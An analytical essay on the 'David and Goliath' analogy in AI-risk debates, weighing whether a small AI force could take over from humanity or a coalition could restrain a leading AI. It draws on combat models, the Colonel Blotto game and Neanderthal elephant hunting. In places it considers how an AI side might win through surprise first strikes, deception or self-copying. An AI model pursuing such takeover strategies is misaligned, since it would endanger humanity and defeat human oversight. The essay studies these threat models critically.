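# Small coordinated forces against large incumbents: the David and Goliath argument and its use in the AI debate

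## What the argument claims and who uses it

The David and Goliath argument reasons by analogy from historical cases in which a small force defeated a much larger or stronger one, and concludes that something similar could happen in a conflict involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from the Hebrew Bible, in which David, a shepherd with a sling, kills the armoured giant Goliath. The incumbent, or Goliath, in each case is the side that starts with more people, wealth, territory or strength.

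Writers on AI draw two conclusions from such cases. One, the takeover argument, is that a small AI force could defeat humanity, as small forces have defeated empires. The other, the coalition argument, is that many weaker agents acting together could defeat or restrain the strongest AI.

The analogy can serve both arguments because it doesn't specify who Goliath is. In the takeover argument, Goliath is humanity, with its armies and billions of people, and David is an AI system that starts with very little and finds the right weapon. Goliath can also be the strongest AI, in which case David is a coalition of people, governments and weaker AI systems that together defeat an opponent none of them could face alone. The biblical story fits the takeover argument somewhat better, because David fights alone while the Israelite army watches, whereas the members of a coalition have to fight together.

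The fullest written case for the takeover argument is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). It argues from the conquests of the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the sixteenth century, that a small force can occasionally seize large parts of the world quickly. Kokotajlo thinks he got the idea from an online comment by a reader called JoshuaFox. A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, adds the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company's rise in India. Its author chose the cases to illustrate ways in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could go wrong, so the list can show that such takeovers happen but not how often similar attempts fail.

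According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly in their book that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The takeover argument covers only one part of that claim, whether an AI side that begins with few resources could win a contest against humanity.

Beren Millidge (2026) argues that a leading AI might beat any single rival and still lose to a coalition of several. The science-fiction writer David Brin reaches a similar position from political history in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wants a range of AI types wide enough for them to check one another and prevent any monolith from forming. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that humanity might gain influence among several superintelligent systems by joining coalitions,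 as small states do in multilateral politics, even if most of those systems did not share human goals.

Both arguments could be right, since each is only about what could happen. A coalition could also form against humanity. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes a scenario in which a group of AI systems attacks humanity prematurely because it expects other AI systems to attack first. On this reading, Cortés struck early because he feared European competitors, and he could easily have lost, so humans might also defeat the first AI systems that attack early.

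The two arguments can conflict on policy, however. One way to stop a single AI company from becoming too powerful is to keep several companies evenly matched. *Could a Company Overpower Nations?* points out that a tighter race leaves developers less room to make their systems safe. This measure, which the coalition argument favours, may therefore increase the danger that the takeover argument describes.

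### Three meanings of "small"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "small", which covers at least three situations.

One kind of small force has fewer but better fighters than its opponent. Francisco Pizarro, as Kokotajlo recounts, entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, who carried weapons their opponents had never faced.

Alternatively, the fighters can be individually weak and win by acting together, as in the standard picture of a band of hunters around a mammoth. Any one hunter is hopelessly outmatched, but the hunters outnumber the mammoth, and their side looks small only if one compares a human body with the animal's.

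Finally, a force can consist of smaller and faster units. Raiders in light boats who attack a galleon, a large armed sailing ship of the kind that carried Spanish treasure, need to arrive when the ship is poorly placed to fight back and leave before help comes. They don't need to outnumber its crew or be better fighters.

The mammoth and the galleon are illustrations, and published arguments about AI use some similar examples. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites Portuguese captains whose ships defeated larger fleets, but those ships also had better guns, so their victories illustrate superior units at least as much as speed. *A Response to the Richards et al* uses rhinos, which physically weaker humans have driven to the brink of extinction. That example is about intelligence rather than a coordinated band against a single animal, and the rhinos' near-extinction is a side effect of human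 aims such as the trade in horn.

Evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others, and sometimes counts against them. If Pizarro won because each of his soldiers was worth many of the enemy's, his victory favors a single superior AI over a league of inferior ones. The coalition argument depends on quantity beating quality, as it does when a group of hunters kills a mammoth. Anyone who cites both cases for the same conclusion has to explain why numbers decided one and not the other.

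Raids have a different limitation. A successful raid shows that a weaker side can strike and escape, but a crown that loses a galleon's cargo keeps its empire, so even many such raids are not an example of conquest. Using raids to support the takeover argument also requires showing that a force able to carry out a raid could take and hold control of everything.

The mechanisms differ too. *Can AI Quantity beat AI Quality?* models the case of many weak attackers as a game in which AI systems try to steal resources from one another. Each attempt is a match, and the odds depend on the players' Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict results from differences in strength. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If draws are impossible and the attempts are independent, eight such players with one try each have a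 1 − (10/11)⁸ chance of at least one success, or about 53%. Numbers help this much only because one success is enough and a failure does not ruin the next attempt. Neither condition held for Pizarro, who had one small force and could not try again if he lost it.

### The inference and what it needs

Written out, the takeover argument has four steps:

1. Small forces have defeated much larger incumbents.
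2. They won because of superior coordination, speed or skill.
3. AI systems will have superior coordination, speed or skill.
4. So the same can happen again, with AI as the small force.

Coordination here means the ability of separate agents to act on one plan at the right time without defecting. The coalition argument has the same structure but involves different agents. Its premises are that leagues of weaker agents have beaten stronger ones by combining, and that the weaker agents in a world of powerful AI will also be able to combine. Its conclusion is that they can therefore restrain the strongest.

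One well-documented victory is enough to show that small forces can win. Showing that they are likely to win, or likely enough to plan around, requires knowing how often they have won within a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. That set has to include the small forces that lost. Chroniclers have more reason to record an astonishing victory than a predictable massacre, and later writers have more reason to retell it. This selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to enter the record, makes famous victories a poor guide to how often small forces win, even when the accounts are true.

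The step about causes is harder, because a small force may have won through disease, a civil war among its enemies, or luck. To credit its coordination, one would want to know how similar forces fared without that coordination. The advantages on the list are also not interchangeable. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later dialogue that includes Kokotajlo, one participant puts weight on Spanish armour, which was similar to what the Aztecs had but better, and expects an AI to design equipment with the same sort of edge. If armour explains the Spanish victory, the parallel claim about AI has to be about equipment, and evidence that AI systems coordinate well is irrelevant to it. Because the second premise joins the advantages with "or", a raid won by speed and a conquest won by diplomacy both count as support for one conclusion, although they support different ones.

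Experiments can help show what AI systems will be like. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a paper on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, compares teams of small language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) with much larger single models on tasks that require tools. Each team has one orchestrator and a few specialised sub-agents with restricted communication. This is a fair test of whether good organisation can make up for individual weakness, but the sub-agents have no separate owners and no reason to defect. A coalition of AI systems that belong to rival companies or states would have to hold together without an orchestrator. The premise also has to be that AI systems will coordinate better than their opponents, because even superb coordination gives them no advantage over opponents who have equally good AI systems working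 for them.

The remaining step, from past to future, requires the old cases and the new one to be alike in whatever respects decided the old ones. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* makes a related comparison: a hospital can treat more illnesses than any person who works in it, so human organisations offer some guide to what a very capable system might do. The guide is limited, because people have no distinction between software and hardware, and a fence that confines people will not necessarily confine a program. This difference strengthens the takeover argument in one respect and weakens it in another. A program can copy itself, so an AI force might be small only at the outset, unlike the 168 Spaniards. But it also runs on chips and electricity that belong, at first, to the incumbent, whereas the conquistadors did not depend on the Inca emperor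 to stay alive.

### Five questions for each case

Because the cases differ so much, it helps to put the same questions to all of them:

1. What was the ratio of numbers? The count should include allies, and it should compare the forces that actually met.
2. How strong was each unit, whether a soldier, a ship or an animal?
3. How well did each side coordinate? A divided incumbent can matter as much as a disciplined challenger.
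4. Who chose when and where to fight?
5. What counted as winning?

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops broke an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. This compares an army with a kingdom, and most of the kingdom's people were nowhere near Hastings, so England's size is a poor guide to the odds on the field. The Normans' unit strength came from heavily armoured cavalry supported by disciplined infantry. Their coordination came from training in tight formation and a feudal system that reliably produced trained warriors.

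The Normans also had good timing, at least partly through luck. William of Normandy landed in the south while King Harold was still in the north, where he had just beaten a Norwegian invasion. After winning, the Normans took the crown and rebuilt landholding, law and the church around their own people. Hastings is therefore decent evidence that an organised minority can hold a country after a victory, but much weaker evidence that a few can beat many in battle. Proponents of the takeover argument usually cite it for both.

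### What the AI side would have to win

The fifth question matters most for AI, because the outcomes that worry people go well beyond anything the Normans achieved. Two terms describe them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), such an agency could, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. The agency could be, for example, a democratic or tyrannical world government or a single dominant AI.

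A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals together. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be inadequate today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI could therefore destroy humanity and itself in the same war without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage in this sense.

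An actor could also hold a decisive strategic advantage, which is a position of strength, and never use it, while states could in principle create a singleton, which is a lasting political arrangement, by treaty and without conquest. The strongest form of the takeover argument combines the two concepts, so that an AI gains the advantage, uses it and keeps control permanently. The main constraint on gaining the advantage is time. Millidge reasons that a self-improving AI would have to double its capability in much less time than the gap between it and its closest competitor, or the competitor would catch up before the lead became decisive.

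The coalition argument starts from the words "all rivals together". Suppose the leader has strength 10 and five rivals have strength 4 each. The leader easily beats any one of them, but their combined strength is 20, so on paper the leader has no decisive strategic advantage. If the rivals lose more than half of that strength to poor communication, mistrust and desertion, however, the leader still wins. The argument therefore depends on the size of the leader's lead and on the share of its combined strength that a coalition can use. Historical cases can inform only estimates of that share.

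*Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes Napoleon among its examples of a single strategist whom contemporaries could hardly match, and adds that only an enormous external coalition could finally dislodge him. His career is therefore a precedent both for a takeover, as of 1807, and for a coalition ending one, in 1815.

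## Mathematical models of many against few

A small force can make up for its lack of numbers if its members fight well enough, and mathematical models of combat show how much better than their opponents they must be. Depending on the kind of fight, ten fighters who face a hundred may each need to be ten times as good as an opponent or a hundred times as good. The takeover argument is much easier to believe in the first case. The same models also show how many weak members a coalition needs to beat a strong opponent.

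### Lanchester's linear and square laws

F. W. Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out the two best-known laws in a series of 1914 articles that became part of his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose a small force has *x* fighters and a large one has *y*. Each member of the small force disables *a* opponents per minute, and each member of the large force disables *b*.

In a gunfight where everyone can see and aim at an enemy, each side loses fighters in proportion to the number of people shooting at it:

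dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = by/ax, or ax dx = by dy. Integrating both sides shows that ax² − by² stays constant throughout the fight. If this quantity starts positive, x can never reach zero, because that would make the quantity negative, so the small force wins. If it starts negative, the large force wins. The two sides are evenly matched when ax² = by². Fighting strength is therefore the quality of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, which is Lanchester's square law.

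A sword fight along an unbroken line is different. Only the people at the front can fight, and each of them faces roughly one opponent. If f duels are going on at a given moment, the losses are:

dx/dt = −bf

dy/dt = −af

Dividing now gives dx/dy = b/a, so ax − by stays constant and strength is quality multiplied by number. This linear law also holds when both sides fire into an area without aiming at individuals. Each side's losses then depend on both the number of targets in the area and the number of shooters, so both rates include the product xy, which cancels in the division.

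Under the linear law, ten fighters evenly match a hundred when 10a = 100b, so each of the ten must be 10 times as effective as an opponent. Under the square law, the condition is 100a = 10,000b, so each must be 100 times as effective.

An extra shooter in a gunfight adds to his side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who does damage sixteen times as fast as a rifleman. Under the square law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. The enemy can aim at each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only as much damage in total as four riflemen.

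Under the square law, a force also loses much of its strength if it fights in separate parts. If 100 fighters meet 140 of equal quality all at once, the 140 win with √(140² − 100²), or about 98, left. If the 100 can instead fight them in two separate halves of 70, the 100 win the first fight with √(100² − 70²), or about 71, left. They then beat the second 70 with √(100² − 70² − 70²), or about 14, left. Lanchester used the same example with 1,000 and 1,400 men, and he counted the second fight as a draw because the numbers are so close. Under the linear law, dividing the 140 would make no difference. The 100 would have 30 left after the first fight and would lose the second.

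MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, extends the result to any number of pieces. If an army is split into N equal parts that fight one after another, its strength is divided by N. This gives a small force only limited help. Ten fighters of ordinary quality have a strength of 100 and a hundred have 10,000, so the ten would draw level only if the hundred came at them one at a time.

A coalition is strongest when its members fight at the same time. In the previous section's example, a leader of strength 10 faced five rivals of strength 4 each. If those figures are numbers of equally good units, the united rivals have a fighting strength of 20² = 400 against the leader's 10² = 100. But if the leader can fight them one by one, their combined fighting strength is only 5 × 4² = 80, and the leader beats all five. Lanchester's historical example was Napoleon's campaign in Italy, where he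 defeated two Austrian armies near Verona before they could join up.

### Which law fits which fight

Lanchester applied the linear law to ancient warfare and to long-range fire at an area, and the square law to aimed fire with modern weapons. He presented these as extremes. Ancient archers could to some extent concentrate their fire on a few opponents, and a larger army could use its numbers to great effect once the enemy broke and ran. To the extent that Pizarro's men fought hand to hand, the linear law is the better guide to their odds, and under it a small force can win with a much smaller advantage per soldier than under the square law.

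The law that applies can also change during a battle. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each again worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 men with rifles. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the gunners have a strength of 100 × 16 = 1,600 against 1,200 and should win. The riflemen's best plan is to advance until they can aim at individual gunners. Even if they lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 100² × 16 = 160,000. A large force should therefore get close quickly, while a small and skilful one should keep its distance or find ground where only a few opponents can reach it.

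Deitchman showed in 1962 that an ambush combines the two laws. The hidden side aims at people it can see, while its victims fire blindly at an area. If x ambushers face y victims, and a and c measure the effects of aimed and blind fire, the equations are dy/dt = −ax for the victims and dx/dt = −cxy for the ambushers. The sides are evenly matched when ax = cy²/2. For ten ambushers to match a hundred victims, each must initially be 50 times as effective as a victim firing blindly, which is half the ratio the square law requires. The ambushers need not be exceptional soldiers to achieve this, since people who cannot see their targets rarely hit them.

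MacKay describes another case that helps the few, in which a technologically superior force faces a very large one. Members of the superior force easily find targets, while most of their opponents cannot get into position to shoot. Early on, the battle can follow something close to the linear law, even though both sides are aiming. The superior force may still lose later, once enough of its opponents can shoot.

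Choosing when and where to fight can thus matter more than a large difference in skill. To match a hundred opponents, ten fighters must each be ten times as effective as an opponent under the linear law and a hundred times as effective under the square law.

### Tests against real battles

These laws are easy to derive, but it is harder to show whether real battles follow them. The standard example in their favour is Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), Engel found in 1954 that the square law matched the daily record of American troop numbers. A 2022 re-evaluation obtained an R² of 0.9937 for the square law, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But it also obtained 0.9027 for the linear law and 0.9414 for a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size. Because all three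 laws fit this well, the battle is weak evidence for any one of them.

The theory fit Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, less well. Turkes and Lucas, whose work the same paper reviews, compared the basic laws with daily casualties and found none of them adequate. MacKay thinks one should expect this, because the equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and people rarely keep careful records in such conditions. Where good records do exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the mismatch more to chance, which makes simulations of particular battles diverge from what happened.

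Some analysts have estimated the law from battle data. In a general model by Bracken, a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and its own numbers raised to a power q. A side's strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This exponent is 2 for the square law, where p = 1 and q = 0, and 1 for unaimed fire, where p = q = 1. MacKay reports that the best values of p and q vary enormously from battle to battle. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, for an exponent of 0.7. If that were a true law of combat, ten fighters would need to be about 5 times as good to match a hundred, since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

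This probably overstates small forces' chances. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, points out that defenders on land use terrain and prepared positions to multiply their firepower. A small army that fights only from behind a wall will do well in the data, and an analyst who leaves out the wall will conclude that numbers matter little. Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, also notes that armies on land often win by pinning the enemy down, which the equations leave out.

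Hughes expects the square law to work better at sea, where ships have no trenches and victory depends on putting the enemy's ships out of action. His best evidence is a thesis by Thomas Beall, who tested simple models on 14 naval battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the battles fairly well when Beall supplied details of what had happened, such as which ships opened fire, for how long and how often they hit. Without those details, he concludes, even a very complicated model cannot predict a battle. Anyone who applies such equations to a future conflict with AI faces a worse version of this problem, because nobody has ever observed the relevant hit rates.

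Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, studied air campaigns including the Battle of Britain and the Falklands, and found that attack and defence follow different rules. Defenders could be effective without large numbers as long as they deterred several attackers at once. An equation that applies the same rule to both sides leaves out this difference.

### Missile salvos and the value of striking first

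Lanchester's forces wear each other down gradually. Modern warships fire missiles in salvos, and one salvo can settle a battle, so Hughes built a separate model for them. Suppose A ships face B ships. Each of the A ships fires α accurate missiles, and each of the B ships can shoot down b₃ missiles and takes b₁ hits to put out of action. The number of B ships that one salvo disables is

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

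and A's losses follow from the same formula with the roles exchanged:

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

Here β is the number of accurate missiles that each B ship fires, a₃ is the number each A ship can shoot down, and a₁ is the number of hits it can take.

In a simple example, two small ships fight a large one. Each small ship fires 4 missiles, shoots down 2 and goes out of action after 4 hits. The large ship has double each of these numbers, so it fires 8, shoots down 4 and goes out of action after 8 hits. The small ships together launch 8 missiles, 4 get through, and the large ship loses half its capacity. It also launches 8, and the 4 that get through are enough to disable one small ship. Each side loses half its force, so the match is even. If the large ship could take only 4 hits, the first salvo would put it out of action, although it would still have twice the firepower and defences of either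 opponent.

In Hughes's model, a side outnumbered two to one needs ships with twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs ships with ten times as much of each. J. V. Chase, an American naval officer who derived equations much like Lanchester's in 1902, doubted that one large ship could meet this standard even at two to one. He thought a ship of double the size might carry double the guns but would also be easier to hit.

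A small force that attacks first does much better in the salvo model than in a model of continuous fire. Hughes uses the example of aircraft carriers in 1942, when one carrier's planes could on average disable one enemy carrier. Suppose three carriers meet two. With continuous gunfire, the larger side would win and lose the equivalent of about 0.76 of a ship. If both sides launch their planes at the same time, the larger side still wins but loses two carriers. If the smaller side finds its enemy first and attacks unanswered, it disables two of the three carriers and should win the battle with its own two against the one that remains.

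Hughes calls such a situation unstable because each side has a great deal of striking power compared with what either can absorb, so a small advantage in timing or scouting can outweigh an advantage in numbers. The takeover argument is most plausible in such conflicts. An AI force that could disable its opponents before they knew of the attack would need much less than the enormous superiority required to win a long exchange. As remedies, Hughes suggests more units and units that are harder to disable. In the journal version of the model, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995), Hughes proposes comparing fleets of equal cost, because nobody can know in advance how and where ships will fight.

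### Colonel Blotto and the number of battlefields

The Colonel Blotto game models the choice of where to send forces, whereas Lanchester's model and the salvo model begin once the forces have met. Farnam Street's *The Colonel Blotto Game* describes two players who divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins the most battlefields wins the game.

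With one battlefield, the larger army always wins. Suppose instead that there are three, and that the stronger player has 120 soldiers and the weaker has 90. If the stronger player sends 40 to each battlefield, the weaker can send 45 to two of them, abandon the third and win two to one. No fixed allocation of the 120 is safe, because the two most weakly held battlefields will have at most 80 soldiers between them, and the weaker player could take both with 90 by guessing the allocation correctly. The stronger player would do better to vary the allocation unpredictably.

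The same reasoning gives a threshold for any odd number of battlefields, n. To win a majority of them against an opponent who spreads out evenly, the weaker side needs more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the opponent's strength. That is two-thirds for three battlefields and three-fifths for five. The fraction keeps falling as n rises, which is why more battlefields help the weaker side, but it always stays above one-half. A side with a tenth of its opponent's troops therefore cannot win a majority against an even spread, however many battlefields there are.

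The weaker side needs much less strength if it has to win at only one site. A hundred guards spread evenly over eleven sites come to about nine per site, so ten raiders can overwhelm any one of them. In general, with n sites, a raider needs just over 1/n of the defender's strength. This applies to a thief or an attacker looking for a single fatal weakness, but a would-be conqueror has to win at least a majority of the sites.

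Farnam Street takes its examples from war and sport. Texas Tech's American football team, which had few highly recruited players, used many formations to force opponents into unfamiliar match-ups, and won over 70% of its games in the years described. It is hard to know how much weight to give this example, and Farnam Street admits that people easily forget the underdogs who tried something similar and failed.

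A force that keeps choosing good battlefields can also wear itself out. *Concentration of Force*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of 15 fighters who surround and defeat 6 members of an army of 43 but lose 4 of their own. Despite that victory, the enemy's advantage grows from about 2.9 to 1 (43 against 15) to about 3.4 to 1 (37 against 11). For the odds to improve, the smaller side's losses have to be less than 15/43 of the enemy's, which here means losing at most two fighters. Local superiority is useful to a small force only if it can keep its losses that low or replace them faster than its opponent can.

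### Many simple AIs against one advanced AI

Gianluca Calcagni, an IT consultant, applied the question to AI in *Can AI Quantity beat AI Quality?*, using the game of theft described in the previous section. Alice has N simple AI systems, each with a probability p of stealing one coin. Bob has one advanced AI with a probability q of stealing C coins. On average, Alice steals Np coins and Bob steals Cq, so Alice steals more when Np is greater than Cq.

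Suppose that a simple AI succeeds once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01), and that the advanced AI succeeds nine times in ten (q = 0.9) and takes 100 coins each time. Bob's AI then steals 90 coins on average, 9,000 times as much as one of Alice's. The law is linear, so Alice needs more than 9,000 agents to beat Bob's average. In a Lanchester gunfight with the same difference in quality, the square law would require only about 95, because weak agents can protect one another by drawing the enemy's fire, which they cannot do in Calcagni's game.

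The game also leaves out the cost of running the agents, as he acknowledges. If both players have the same budget, each of Alice's agents has to cost less than 1/9,000 as much as Bob's agent.

Alice and Bob steal the same amount on average, but Alice's income is steadier. With exactly 9,000 agents that succeed or fail independently, her haul has a variance of Np(1 − p), or about 89, and a standard deviation of about 9 coins, so she will nearly always steal between 70 and 110. Bob gets either 100 coins or nothing, which gives a variance of C²q(1 − q) = 900 and a standard deviation of 30. He still steals more than Alice in roughly three rounds out of four, but the one round in ten when he gets nothing brings his average down to hers.

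Alice's steadiness depends on her agents' independence, which Calcagni assumes in a footnote. Copies of a single program are probably not independent, because they have the same weaknesses and a defence that stops one may stop them all. In the extreme case, all 9,000 succeed or fail together. Alice's average is still 90 coins, but she steals 9,000 in one round out of a hundred and nothing in the other ninety-nine. Her standard deviation rises from about 9 coins to nearly 900.

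A very small correlation is enough to do most of the damage. If any two agents' results have a correlation of ρ, Alice's variance is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A ρ of 0.01 would be hard to notice by watching a few agents, but it makes the term in brackets about 91 and the standard deviation about 90 coins, three times Bob's. Her haul is about as predictable, relative to its average, as that of 99 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

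Correlation has the same effect on the chance of at least one success. In the previous section's example, eight chess players, each 400 Elo points weaker than their opponent, had about a 53% chance of at least one win. If all eight make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 9%, the same as one player's. Correlation also matters in missile combat. Michael Armstrong used computer simulations of 486 scenarios to test a version of the salvo model that includes chance. The model was generally very accurate, but less so when the missiles' results were positively correlated.

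This is a reason to want a coalition whose members differ from one another, as David Brin does when he asks for a wide range of AI types. A thousand copies of one weak system add much less security than one would expect from their number. An opposing AI force made up of copies is also prone to failing together, though the copies' similarity may make it easy for them to agree on a plan. The equations take the overlap between members' errors as given, but experiments with teams of AI agents can measure it.

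Calcagni then discusses tactics, but he swaps his two players without saying so, giving Bob the many simple AIs and Alice the few advanced ones. With the names corrected, the side with advanced AIs can attempt a blitzkrieg, a lucky first strike that takes so many coins that the other side can no longer afford to run its agents. The side with many AIs can wage a guerrilla campaign, attacking most of its opponent's resources at once and inflicting small but continual losses on a defender who can respond in only a few places. Calcagni concludes that neither approach is clearly better.

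One of his rules lets AI systems that cooperate add their Elo ratings together. Two players rated 1,000 would then count as 2,000 and have an expected score of about 97% against a player rated 1,400. But only differences between Elo ratings have a meaning. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating leaves the odds in every individual match unchanged, yet the pair would now count as 4,000 against 2,400 and be almost certain to win. The rule makes the value of an alliance depend on an arbitrary starting point, so readers should be cautious about taking the game further. The comparison of Np with Cq does not use the rule and is unaffected.

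### What the models assume away

All of these models are simpler than the conflicts people worry about, and their most obvious omission is deception. Lanchester's equations take both sides' numbers as given. Hughes's model can represent poor scouting, but only by multiplying a side's striking power by a guessed number between 0 and 1. Calcagni's game has no hidden information, and he expects that adding some would help advanced AIs, which could set complicated traps. None of the equations represent an AI winning by persuading its opponents that there is no conflict.

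The models also leave out surrender. Lanchester's fights go on until one side has nobody left, whereas real forces withdraw or give up much earlier. Hughes recalls the torpedo attack that the German fleet launched in desperation at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The torpedoes hit nothing, so the attack would count for nothing in the salvo model. But the British commander saw their wakes and turned his battleships away, which let the German fleet escape. A small force can gain far more from the fear it causes than from the damage it does. Fear can also make a small force collapse while the equations still give it a chance.

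Alliances are a particular problem for the coalition argument, because the square law gives a united force its large advantage by assuming that every member fights. *Concentration of Force* compares the decision to join a coalition to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts the others should go for the rabbit, even if everybody would prefer the stag. Ten people can therefore fail to resist one determined opponent even if none of them is weak or on the opponent's side. The number of allies may also change during the conflict, and a leading AI and a coalition opposing it might both be growing, whereas the armies in Lanchester's model can only shrink.

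Finally, the models hold skill constant, although people learn. Hughes could describe the carrier battles of 1942 without a separate term for defence, but by June 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had improved so much that he had to add one to get a respectable fit. In Calcagni's game, learning can overturn the result. Suppose Alice sends her simple AIs in batches of 1,000, and Bob learns enough from each batch to halve the success rate of the next. The batches bring in 10 coins, then 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20, so no number of agents will match the advanced AI's 90. If Alice's agents learn instead, and double their success rate with each batch, they reach 90 coins in the fourth batch, within 4,000 attempts instead of 9,000.

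## Small hunting bands and large animals

A band of hunters killing a mammoth is a familiar example of weak individuals beating a stronger opponent by acting together. In theory their odds are good, since under the square law ten hunters are an even match for an animal a hundred times as dangerous as any one of them. Archaeologists have strong evidence that people killed very large animals. They know much less about how many people took part and how often hunts failed, and they still disagree about whether hunting drove species to extinction.

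### The elephants of Neumark-Nord

The best evidence of such hunting comes from Neumark-Nord, a group of former lakes in central Germany where Neanderthals lived about 125,000 years ago. Their largest prey was the straight-tusked elephant, whose males weighed up to 13 tonnes, about twice as much as African elephants today. In *Hunting and processing of straight-tusked elephants 125.000 years ago*, Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and colleagues (2023) examined 3,122 remains from at least 57 elephants, which an earlier team had rescued from an open-cast mine.

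Nearly every group of bones had cut marks from stone tools, often in the same places on different animals. The Neanderthals had scraped meat from the limb bones and taken the feet apart to reach the fat inside. Wolves and hyenas had left few tooth marks, and had made some of those after the butchering. The Neanderthals apparently got to the carcasses first, while the meat was fresh.

The Neanderthals could have done all this to elephants that had died naturally, so the case for hunting rests mostly on which elephants died. Earlier researchers had worked out the ages of 35 of them and found that about 94% were over 25, with far more males than expected. No known elephant population, living or fossil, has died off in that pattern. Adult male elephants today usually live apart from the herds, and if the extinct species did the same, hunters could approach a male without facing the herd. Gaudzinski-Windheuser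 and colleagues conclude that the Neanderthals chose these animals because they offered the most food for the least risk.

If so, the hunters killed the strongest individuals and mostly left alone the weaker ones that lived in groups. People usually cite big-game hunting to show what a group of attackers can do, but Neumark-Nord is also some evidence that a group of defenders can deter attackers.

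Nobody knows how the Neanderthals made the kills. Researchers have found spear wounds on deer at the site but not on the elephants. The idea that hunters trapped elephants in pits or mud and then speared them comes from comparison with recent hunters. A lone male stuck in mud by accident would leave much the same bones, so it is hard to tell how much the kills depended on mud.

The size of the hunting party is just as uncertain. Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues estimate that a 10-tonne male provided at least 2,500 daily rations, enough for 25 people for three months or 100 people for nearly a month. They also estimate that 25 people would have needed three to five days to butcher it and preserve the meat. But these figures are about the people who ate the elephant, and a much smaller party could have killed it and then fetched the others. Another selection effect is that failed hunts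 are missing from the evidence, because an elephant that escaped left no butchered bones by the lake.

Gaudzinski-Windheuser, Kindler and Roebroeks later reported similar butchering at two other sites of the same age on the North European plain, in *Widespread evidence for elephant exploitation by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* (2023). For *Life histories of straight-tusked elephants from the Last Interglacial Neanderthal site* (2026), Armaroli, Lugli and colleagues measured strontium isotopes (atoms of strontium that differ in mass) in four teeth from Neumark-Nord. The mix of isotopes varies with the local bedrock, so each tooth records where the elephant fed over eight to ten years.

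Two of the male elephants had probably fed up to 300 km away before they died at Neumark-Nord, although glaciers may have carried rock with a similar strontium signature closer to the site. If the elephants did travel that far, the hunters did not need to follow them. They could choose where to fight by waiting at lakes that attracted animals.

### Mammoth hunters in North America

The North American evidence is more contested. It mainly concerns the Clovis people, who spread across much of the continent about 13,000 years ago and made stone points with a groove at the base.

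Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, estimated a Clovis woman's diet from carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the bones of her son, who died in Montana at about 18 months old. Prey species differ in their proportions of these isotopes, and people who eat them take on a similar mix. The team corrected the boy's values for breastfeeding and compared them with those of animals from the region. Mammoth provided an estimated 35% to 39% of his mother's protein, depending on which prey the model included, and small mammals only about 4%. Among the predators in the comparison, her diet was closest to that of the scimitar-toothed cat, which probably specialised in young mammoths.

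The estimates are rough, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 percentage points. In the model with only four kinds of prey, elk provided as much protein as mammoth. The values for mammoth and for elk came from two animals each. The archaeologist David Meltzer told The New York Times (2024) that the paper generalizes too quickly from "a single data point in Montana" to extinctions across a hemisphere. Chatters and colleagues say that one individual's diet is not direct evidence about the cause of the extinctions, though they think hunting may have played a part.

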